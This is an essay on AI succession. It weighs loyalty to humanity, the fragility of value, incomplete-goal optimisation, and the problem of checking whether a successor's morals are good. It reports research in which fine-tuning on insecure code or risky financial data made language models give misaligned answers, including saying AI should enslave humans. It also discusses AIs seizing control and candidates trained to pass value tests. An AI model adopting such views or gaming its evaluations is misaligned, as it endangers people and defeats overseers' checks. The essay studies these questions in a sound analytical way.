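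Panickssery doesn't want humans to stay as they are forever. She accepts very gradual improvement if each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which apes raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over. She might accept a fast computer simulation of human evolution, provided that everyone in it lived a full life and wasn't just a step towards their descendants. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

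Panickssery says her preference is hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he also has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another thought this a poor analogy, because a taste for revenge ruins other things we want, whereas we can prefer humans without giving up much. The first reader disagreed: he also wants a world with many kinds of happy minds, and a preference for humans could exclude them. He is right that biology can't settle whether people should endorse the preference. They still have to decide that themselves, and Panickssery evidently does endorse it.

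It is also unclear who belongs to "our own kind". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists who reject AI succession still want posthumans to take over from our biological species. These posthumans would be transformed people, who might have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Other people say they are loyal to everyone alive today but feel no closer to humans thousands of years from now than to future AIs. They could welcome a successor that treated the present generation well. An appeal to loyalty won't persuade them unless they share Panickssery's concern for the whole line of descent.

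Some opponents of succession want a reason beyond their own preference for humans. They suspect that engineers who love the beauty of mathematics come to believe that goodness must also be something purer than human life. They answer that finding a proof beautiful is evidence that it is good for a mind to contemplate proofs, not that the proof would have value if nobody appreciated it. This is a good objection to filling the universe with unconscious machines, but it gives no reason to prefer a human mathematician to a conscious AI that enjoys the same proof.

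### Why belief in succession spreads

Panickssery explains her own preference by its biological origin. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit gives a cultural explanation of the opposite view. He argues that people constantly recombine old ideas, and that combinations that relieve a widespread discomfort tend to spread, whether or not they are true.

Most people who build AI have heard the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, and they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, or afraid of being on the wrong side of history. The belief that AI is our rightful heir relieves this discomfort by letting them see themselves as heroes and their own obsolescence as progress. Kulveit thinks the belief also draws on ideas that people already find attractive, such as the campaign against racism, guilt about the environment and the thought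 that AIs are our children.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation in San Francisco that fits part of this account. Someone building AI at a big lab told her he saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than his real fear, that everyone might die. He seems to have found relief in the idea that the outcome was inevitable, but not in any idea of heroism.

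But a comforting belief can be true. A nervous passenger might believe that flying is safe because she couldn't board the plane otherwise, and she would be right. Kulveit thinks the case for succession is false and dangerous, but he leaves his counter-arguments to an appendix. He argues there, for example, that humans could become much wiser before deciding whether to hand over to AI, and that most people want their children to inherit the future. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on whether anyone finds succession comforting.

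One critic told Kulveit that much the same essay could have been written about AI safety. People who warn that AI may kill everyone can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about belief in doom.

An explanation like Kulveit's has more force against someone who has no argument. If an engineer believes in succession only because it feels right, learning why it would feel right to someone in that job is a reason to distrust the feeling. Evolution would presumably favour loyalty to humanity too, but that origin is less of a problem for Williams because he doesn't say that loyalty detects some fact about the universe. He does need people to go on endorsing it once they know where it came from.

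### Whether an AI could claim the same right

Some opponents of succession think people need to be more territorial. On this view, we may defend our own part of the universe and pursue our goals because they are ours, without first proving that those goals are objectively best.

A critic of this view asks why an AI shouldn't be territorial about the whole universe. The founders of AI companies could also dismiss arguments against succession by saying they are protecting their own projects. If researchers pursue their goal of building powerful AI, and the AI then pursues its goal of taking over, self-assertion will have caused the succession it was meant to prevent.

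The best answer is probably to put limits on self-assertion that apply to everyone. Panickssery hopes other people will agree that everyone may prefer their own family, but she doesn't expect them to prefer hers. Under such a rule, parents can put their children first but can't take food from the neighbours' children. Similarly, an AI could pursue its own goals with its own resources but couldn't seize ours. The limits would also restrict the founders, because a company that builds something capable of taking over puts everyone else's share at risk.

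These limits wouldn't prevent every kind of succession. The critic points out that humans could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights. People might sell their land to AIs and let AIs run their companies, one voluntary deal at a time, until humans controlled little. To stop this, governments would have to forbid some of these deals. Loyalty might persuade human voters to support such laws, but an AI would have no reason to share it.

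People could also stop looking for a rule that both sides would accept. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. His view may be enough for dealing with an AI that is trying to kill people, but it is little help in deciding how to live with a peaceful AI that wants a fair share of the world.

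Someone who refuses a successor out of loyalty doesn't have to claim that humans are wiser, happier or kinder than it is. Even if Davidson proved that AI behaves better than people do, this person could accept the proof and still refuse. But they can no longer claim that an outsider ought to see the refusal as right. If the AI asks why humans should keep control, they can answer that they are human and want humanity to continue, but the AI can understand that answer without being persuaded by it.

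They face the same difficulty with humans who don't feel this loyalty or have stopped feeling it. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took him to mean that AI should replace us. If he did, Williams offers no proof that Musk was right in 2015 and is wrong now, though Musk's friends could still ask him what he wants for his children.

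## How exact a successor's values would have to be

People who are loyal to humanity in Williams's way can refuse a successor however good its values are. Anyone who would accept a successor with good enough values needs to know how good those values must be. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky answers that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. If he is right, a successor with nearly human values might be little better than one that wanted only to make paperclips. His answer combines the claim that human values are complex with the claim that they are fragile, and people often treat the two claims as one.

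### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures what humans value. Yudkowsky's article *Complexity of value* (2016) supports it with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. Loosely grouped, they are:

- being alive, conscious, active, healthy and strong
- pleasure, happiness and contentment
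- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty, harmony and the experience of art
- virtue, love, friendship, cooperation and a just distribution of good and bad things
- power, achievement, self-expression and freedom
- peace and security, but also adventure and novelty
- the respect of other people

Yudkowsky argues that freedom belongs on the list separately from happiness. In his example, a weak AI that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom, because that often makes them a little happier. A powerful one would find a more efficient method, such as building huge numbers of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness. If we object to that, we must want freedom for some reason other than happiness.

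He also imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing virtual world. When the programmer says that relationships should be real, the AI asks which relationships are worth being happy about. Each of the programmer's answers contains something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

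Fragility of value is the claim that a future shaped by values slightly different from human ones could lose nearly all its worth. Yudkowsky says that if a complete description of worthwhile happiness takes up 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%.

The length of a description doesn't determine how exact it has to be. A phone number is short, but one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, while a long novel is still readable with a misprint on every page. The length of Frankena's list therefore doesn't show that a successor would have to get every item right.

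Yudkowsky's case for fragility rests mostly on three imaginary minds, each of which has nearly all our values:

- One lacks only boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- One wants the feelings we enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- One wants everything we want except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

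He claims only that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every one would. A successor that didn't care about reputation, for example, might do very well. The examples all remove a value completely, so we learn less from them about a successor that has all our values but gets each of them slightly wrong.

### Averages and products

How much value such a successor would lose depends on how different goods combine. Suppose there are ten goods, and a future gets a score between 0 and 1 for each. The future's overall value might be the average of the scores or their product.

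| Scores for the ten goods | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

If value is an average, the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines creates a future 90% as good as it could be, but if value is a product, that future is worthless.

Multiplying the scores also shows how complexity could make fragility worse. A successor that scores 0.9 on every good has an average of 0.9, however many goods there are. But it needs about 0.99 on each of ten goods to get a product of 0.9, or about 0.999 on each of a hundred.

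In an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the view that a future's value is something like the product of several factors. In their examples, a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a world of happy, varied drones without freedom. Similarly, a life that goes well in every way except for severe chronic pain may be much closer in value to an average life than to the best lives.

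In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the top 0.1% score at least 0.48. A future can score well on most factors and still have a low overall value. For example, six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

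Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could happen even in a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and do more or less as they like. Without noticing anything wrong, these people might own conscious digital minds the way we own software, or settle one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives.

But treating value as a product has an implication that most people would find hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and measure everything in between by gambles between those two. If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.35, then a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of extinction is better than having the utopia for certain. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they find that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow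 range of futures comes close to the best. For instance, if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a near-best future has to use almost all the available resources, and use them in a very specific way.

Futures that humans control also score poorly under a fussy theory. MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10% as good as it could be. So showing that a successor would fall far short of the ideal is not enough to show that humans should stay in charge.

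The common-sense utopia might be wonderful and still get a low score for falling "short of the ideal", because the best feasible future is so much better. Yudkowsky predicts a much worse future, one so dull that we wouldn't mourn its loss.

### Carlsmith's versions of the claim

In 2024, Carlsmith separated several ideas that people call fragility. One is that if an agent with settled values slightly different from yours optimises the world intensely for them, you will find little of value in the result. Another is that two minds that start out slightly different will want different things after careful reflection.

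A successor that started out nearly human, and reflected before it acted, would be a serious danger only if reflection leads similar minds to different values and those different values recommend very different worlds. Either idea could be true without the other. Many kinds of mind might reach the same values on reflection, so a successor could start with somewhat different values and still arrive at ours. Or reflection might lead minds to different values that still recommend similar worlds.

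Carlsmith also asks how intense the optimisation has to be. Even an AI that wanted paperclips only mildly would leave little room for what humans want, but wanting paperclips is a large difference from human values. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of each. It might behave just as we would like in familiar situations, and the difference might show only when it could choose from a much wider range of options, including very strange ones.

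Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a strong argument that dividing power among many AIs makes things go better when none of them has our values, though many people expect dividing power to help in general. For example, dividing power among a hundred AIs wouldn't do much for us if each wanted a different kind of office supply.

### Optimising an incomplete list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens when a machine optimises for only some of the things people want. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine's goal includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L.

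The paper's example is a website that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four values. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and none of them can fall below 0. The last column shows what would happen if the four goods were multiplied together.

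| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the system maximises | Sum of all four | Product of all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0 |

The system helps people at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. But nothing makes it stop at 5, and it eventually leaves people worse off than they were before it started.

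Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization process settles, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which this is disastrous. It concerns the set of world states that resources would allow and that have at least some level of utility, u, ignoring the lower limits on attributes. For every u, this set must be compact, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in one direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimising for any incomplete goal eventually pushes utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that a missing attribute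 can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the missing attributes might not be able to fall very far. If the website had started with 3 for every attribute, a total of 12, the system would have left people better off, with a total of 14.14. The condition is too strong because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and optimising for the wrong thing can clearly do harm even if there is such a limit.

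Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose that some good missing from the goal is above its minimum today, and that every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's world. Optimising for the incomplete goal will then eventually make things worse than they are now. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers might end up publishing nothing but variations of the same one. If no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing all significance, the department would be worse off than when it started.

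Most people would say that any world without conscious experience is worse than ours, so a successor that left experience off its list of values would be a disaster. It is much less clear that every world without adventure is worse than ours, since ours contains so much misery. How exact a successor's values have to be therefore depends on which goods they leave out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people could benefit from a machine with an incomplete goal if they kept changing the goal to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees some improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that people would have to measure all the goods to know which ones to include, and that they use incomplete goals because some goods are hard to measure. But he agrees that changing the goal can sometimes help,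 and suggests that people could at least stop the machine when things seem to be getting worse.

People can correct the list of values for a machine they control. If they hand over control permanently, they lose that chance, so the list has to be much better from the beginning.

### Small errors in a complete list

A successor might care about everything on the list and still have the wrong priorities. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

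They also show that an AI can agree with people almost everywhere and still want the worst possible outcome. In their railway example, an AI controls two switches, and each can send a train straight ahead or make it turn. The trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
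| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three of the four settings, but it will choose the crash. With 20 switches there would be 2²⁰ settings, just over a million. An AI could be right about all but one of them and still pick the one it is wrong about.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for a world that can vary continuously. However small the permitted disagreement, some set of values will pass the test and still favour the worst possible state. They construct such values by adding a narrow spike to human values at that state. A test that samples situations at random will almost certainly miss the spike, but an AI that searches for its favourite outcome will find it.

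They acknowledge that such values aren't "particularly natural" and that they have shown only that catastrophic values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The result still shows that a successor's average accuracy is a poor measure of safety, because the errors that matter most are about the outcomes it ranks highest.

How the successor chooses also matters. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random from a top fraction of their options. Suppose an AI has 1,000 options and mistakenly ranks a terrible one highest. If it always picks the option it ranks highest, disaster is certain. If it picks at random from its top 100, the risk is 1%. But choosing at random gives up some of the benefit of finding the best option, and a 1% risk is still high if the terrible option would destroy everything of value.

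### Grace's case for good enough

Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), doubts that an AI's values need to be anything like perfectly accurate. She points out that in the usual scenarios, someone writes down a list of values and forgets something important. Modern AI learns from examples instead. Someone describing a human face in words might forget to mention nostrils. A system trained on many photographs of faces makes mistakes too, but it rarely leaves out the nostrils. Grace expects learned values to be wrong in similarly minor ways.

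She also thinks the danger depends on how suddenly AI takes over. If AI gradually becomes a larger part of the world, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they can do so faster than its influence grows. The world already has companies and political processes that don't share broad human values, and laws and social pressure keep them more or less in line. She doesn't find it obvious that imperfect AI would be worse. Even if people eventually lost the ability to correct it, she thinks the result might be a wonderful utopia, though not the best one imaginable.

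One reviewer complained that Grace and her critics were arguing about an incomplete question. Fragility measures how sensitive an outcome is to a change, so the question has to specify what changes and what happens next. The same flaw in an AI's values might be harmless if the AI is one adviser among many but fatal if it maximises without limit. Another commenter said that people also need to define a "small" error, because two things that seem similar to us may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world.

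Critics also object to the comparison with faces. When a system draws a typical face, it stays close to the photographs it learned from. A successor that optimised for good outcomes would be more like a system searching for the image that scores highest as a face, which might not look like a face at all. People are also very good at telling when a picture of a face is wrong, but much worse at recognising good worlds. If a terrible plan looked excellent to human judges, an AI that had learned from them would probably make the same mistake.

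Grace's defenders answer that her point was more modest. Yudkowsky once criticised a proposal to build an AI that learned to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, because he expected it to learn the wrong thing. Language models can now discuss in detail how real happiness differs from a forced smile. This counts against the expectation that AI would learn only a crude imitation of human concepts.

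Others reply that the problem was always whether AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. Both sides have a point. Yudkowsky and his colleagues did once worry about whether AI could learn such complicated concepts in time, and language models have made that worry much less pressing. But an AI could still understand human values without caring about them, just as a con artist can understand exactly what a victim values.

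### How trained values generalise

Yudkowsky's article gives a reason to expect AI to learn facts more reliably than values. Reasoning about facts has a fairly simple core, so a mind that learns to find fruit and avoid snakes may go on to discover the laws of physics. He thinks values have no such core. An AI trained to behave well on some problems might therefore behave badly on a very different one.

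Recent experiments on language models complicate this. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, using a dataset of 6,000 coding tasks, as Nature Asia reports. After this further training, or fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026). When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

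Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It differs from removing a model's safeguards. They found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to accept such requests didn't show the same broad misalignment.

Training on risky financial data can cause misalignment, as training on insecure code can. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), such training raised the rate of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Shifting the trained model's internal activity in a direction that had represented honesty in the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The training had evidently not erased the model's representation of honesty.

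The effect depends on what the training seems to be for. If researchers present the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation. It reports that harmful training in four unrelated areas draws on the same small set of internal directions, which it interprets as a persona. The model already has these directions before the fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked them during fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

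Much about these results is still uncertain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted the pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that some measurements confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. It tests for eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It also says that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

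These findings are worrying for someone choosing a successor, because a small flaw in training can affect much more than the behaviour being trained. But it is encouraging that they also suggest a language model's values are connected, so training doesn't have to get each one right separately. If bad conduct in one area makes a model worse in others, good conduct might make it better in others too, though these experiments mostly tested the effects of bad conduct.

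This would matter a great deal if value is a product. MacAskill's toy model treats the five factors as independent, which makes the chance that their product exceeds 0.5 less than 0.1%. If the successor's general character instead determined all five, so that they always had the same score, each factor's average score would still be 0.5, but the chance of a product above 0.5 would be about 13%. A successor's values would have to be just as exact, but training would be much more likely to produce values that exact.

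*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) studied the preferences of seven models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The researchers fitted a single ranking to each model's choices in each area. These rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average, and the least accurate of the 28 rankings predicted 88.9%.

Consistent preferences can still be bad. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a similar method to work out how models trade some lives against others. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Its developers presumably didn't intend this, and few people who read its ordinary answers would guess it. This is closer to the restaurant case than to the mind without boredom, because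 the model places some value on everyone's life but gets the trade-offs wrong.

It is less clear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about economic content but sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. Adding an option that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed how they chose between those two, as if someone switched from tea to coffee on hearing that the café also sold stale coffee. Present models therefore don't behave like agents that single-mindedly maximise one set of values, though a successor might.

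### Fragile by whose standards

Like his argument about improvement, Yudkowsky's claim that a future would be nearly worthless relies on human standards, so it can't persuade someone who rejects them. A person who really cared only about spreading life through the galaxy wouldn't mind if the future lacked friendship.

The claim also applies in reverse. If a successor's values differ slightly from ours, a future we had optimised would look nearly worthless to the successor. A paperclip-maker would see a galaxy of happy families as a waste of iron. The fragility of value gives each side a reason to fear the other, but it doesn't establish which of them is right.

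### Other people's values

Humans also differ from one another. In his 2024 essay "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith argues that if small differences in values are so dangerous, we should be afraid of other people too.

Carlsmith's argument starts from extremal Goodhart, a general reason to expect fragility. Two standards that agree over a limited range of options can disagree at the extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland. It doesn't matter which train you take on that stretch, but one ends up in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander jokes that, taken to extremes, one theory might fill the universe with rats on heroin and the other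 with people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

The argument also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe of blissful experiences that never varied or had no connection to reality. Yudkowsky uses both futures to show how value could be lost, so by his standards these friends might be as dangerous as paperclip-makers. Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which pleasure was best, and each would think the others had wasted the universe. Carlsmith follows the logic until you can trust only yourself, and then only your present self, because reading a book might change your values slightly.

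Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks many people would create a future far better than paperclips. But anyone who uses the fragility of value as an argument against AI successors, and not against other humans, has to explain the difference. They might say that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, or that most people's wishes are modest enough to satisfy with a small share of the universe. Carlsmith regards the hope of agreement as a convenient guess that nobody has yet defended, and asks why an AI's wishes couldn't be modest too.

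If fragility isn't much of a danger between humans, it may not be much of a danger from an AI with fairly similar values. If it is a serious danger, then people have a reason to avoid giving complete control of the future to anyone, human or AI.

### Human values as a rough proxy

Some people who want an impartial standard still use the fragility of value to argue for human control. They accept that human values aren't perfectly impartial but think they are a decent approximation compared with most values a mind could have. Many humans care about strangers and some care about other species, whereas a mind with randomly chosen values probably wouldn't care about anyone.

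One plausible explanation for why humans are unusual in this respect is that our ancestors evolved to care about their relatives, then to return favours, and then to protect their reputations among people who gossiped. Eventually some of them extended this concern to people who could never repay them. A mind with a different history would have no particular reason to develop the same concern.

This is a good argument against handing the future to a successor whose values are drawn at random, which is also what the toy model from one of Barnett's critics assumes. But a language model trained on human writing, and then trained to be considerate, might have picked up the concern for strangers without the evolutionary history that produced it. Defenders of the fragility argument would then have to show that the remaining differences matter more than humans' own failures of impartiality. That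 is far from obvious when, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, humans keep tens of billions of farm animals a year in misery.

Fine-tuning experiments give a reason for caution. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of bad code was enough to make it talk about enslaving people. A model that has learned from human writing has also learned about human cruelty. Human culture contains the values of both abolitionists and slave traders, and training on all of it doesn't determine which of them the successor will resemble.

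## Whether people could verify that a successor is good

Because so much depends on which human values a successor has absorbed, people would want to test it before handing anything over to it. The obvious test is to ask it moral questions and compare its answers with their own. Agreement wouldn't show that the successor is any wiser than the people testing it, and if it disagreed, they couldn't easily tell whether it had seen something they missed or had gone wrong.

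Suppose the merchants of Bristol had been able to build AI advisers in 1750. One adviser says the slave trade is respectable, another says it is an atrocity, and a third says it is wicked to wear shoes. The merchants would probably have kept the first and scrapped the other two. They would have been right to scrap the third, but they couldn't have told it apart from the second by comparing the advisers' answers with their own opinions.

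People can use agreement with human values to screen out clearly bad successors, since an AI that approves of torture for fun should fail any sensible test. If someone claims only that AIs live up to human standards more reliably than humans do, agreement is also most of what they need to show. But if the reason for handing over to an AI is that it knows better than we do, then sooner or later it has to disagree with us and be right.

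### The credentials problem

Philosophers raised this difficulty about human experts long before anyone applied it to AI. Michael Cholbi called it the credentials problem in 2007. He argued that people who can already answer hard moral questions don't need a moral expert, and that people who can't answer them can't tell whether an expert's answers are correct. Sarah McGrath made a related point in 2008. According to Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), she thought we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right.

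Weather forecasting has such a check. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can write down a forecaster's predictions and compare them with the weather. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain, her forecasts deserve some trust.

Non-experts can check some fields only indirectly. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, points out that most of us can't judge a paper in particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and anyone can see whether a reactor works. He calls a field a cognitive island if non-experts can't check it either directly or through another field. He thinks morality is a likely example, because an immoral person won't recognise good moral advice and no field with visible results seems to depend on moral discoveries. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral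 expertise consists partly in knowing the best moral theory. If so, an examiner may have to know which theory is best before certifying anyone.

Nguyen thinks Cholbi's original conclusion is too pessimistic. A person with a fairly good moral sense may be able to find a good adviser and learn from them. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose a bad adviser, who will make him worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. People choosing a successor could fall into the same trap if they preferred one that shared their blind spots.

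McGrath later conceded that the abolitionists had good reason to distrust defenders of the slave trade, because a lot of money was at stake. We know from subjects with clearer answers that money distorts people's judgement. Sherman concludes that even if we can't identify moral experts, we can sometimes tell that one side is more likely to be mistaken. Similarly, if an AI's moral advice always increased its developer's profits, people would have reason to distrust it without first settling any moral dispute. People could use this method to rule out a candidate, but not to show that the remaining candidates are wise.

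Another possible check is to look at what happens to people who take the advice. If a counsellor's clients keep mending their marriages, and nothing else in their lives has changed, she is probably giving good advice. Seeing that their lives have improved takes some moral judgement, but much less than advising them does. This check works well for everyday problems, but less well when doing the right thing is expensive, as it would have been for a Bristol merchant who gave up slaving, or when the results won't appear for centuries.

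People can use an AI's help without treating it as a moral authority. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a teacher who knows he should mark a disruptive student's paper on its merits but worries that he will be too harsh, so he asks a colleague what mark it deserves. Nobody finds this strange, but it would be much stranger if he slapped someone at a seminar and his only defence was that his colleague had told him it was permissible. AIs could help people apply principles they already hold, as the colleague does with the marking. But a successor would also have to make decisions that people can't derive from their own principles.

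### What a pass is worth

Tests can be informative even if they are imperfect. How informative they are depends on how often bad candidates pass.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible successors are good. Good ones pass a certain test 95% of the time, and bad ones pass it 20% of the time. Developers might then train the bad ones until they also pass 95% of the time, without making them better in any other way.

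| Bad candidates | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Chance that a candidate that passed is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training on the test | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 95 ÷ 275, or about 35% |
| After training on the test | 95 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 95 ÷ 950, or 10% |

Before the training, a pass raises the chance that a candidate is good from 10% to about 35%, but afterwards a pass leaves it at 10%. The developers may have meant no harm and only rewarded answers they approved of, much as schools drill pupils on past exam papers.

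The 10% starting figure is invented, and people who disagree about succession would also disagree about it. If half the candidates were good, passing the original test would raise the chance that a candidate is good to about 83%.

More tests can help. If a second test had the same pass rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, a candidate that passed both would have about a 71% chance of being good. But if the 180 bad candidates passed the first test because they are skilled at giving approved answers, they will probably pass the second for the same reason, so the second test will add almost no information.

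### Easy cases and checked arguments

One response to the dilemma is to test a candidate on questions with known answers and then trust it on the others. Bentham's Bulldog describes a version proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would find out which did best in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask that one about ethics.

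A reader on Forethought's site replied that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the test should also include moral cases where people are confident of the answer. The reader answered that people would still need a way to decide which answers to mark as right.

Easy moral cases also fit many different sets of values. Suppose an AI thinks a being matters more the more intelligent and sensitive it is. It would save a child before a dog, and would rather swat a mosquito than kick a puppy. It might give the expected answer to thousands of such questions. But if someone worked out how to build minds as far above us as we are above dogs, the AI would conclude that those minds should have our resources.

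Supporters of a handoff reply that human philosophers also disagree about hard cases, even when they agree about easy ones. If an AI did at least as well as the best philosophers on familiar problems, these supporters see no reason to expect it to do worse than them on unfamiliar ones. This may be a reason to prefer the AI to a philosopher, but it doesn't give anyone a way to check either of them.

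People could instead check the AI's reasoning. In mathematics, a computer can verify every step of a proof that is too long for anyone to read, so nobody has to trust the author. People can also check whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises, and good arguments helped change minds about slavery. But people have to judge the premises for themselves. Suppose an argument has 20 independent premises and a reader thinks each is 97% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If the conclusion seems appalling, she could reasonably decide that at least one premise is false, even if she can't say which.

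Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because he thinks people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher than to write as well as he did. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The AIs that did best would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that.

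Another reader asked why we should believe that people can recognise philosophy better than their own. Philosophy has no equivalent of Magnus Carlsen's wins at chess, so the evidence that a philosopher is good is mostly the opinion of other philosophers. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it. But they disagree about what a philosopher's moral expertise consists of, so they might judge the same AI very differently.

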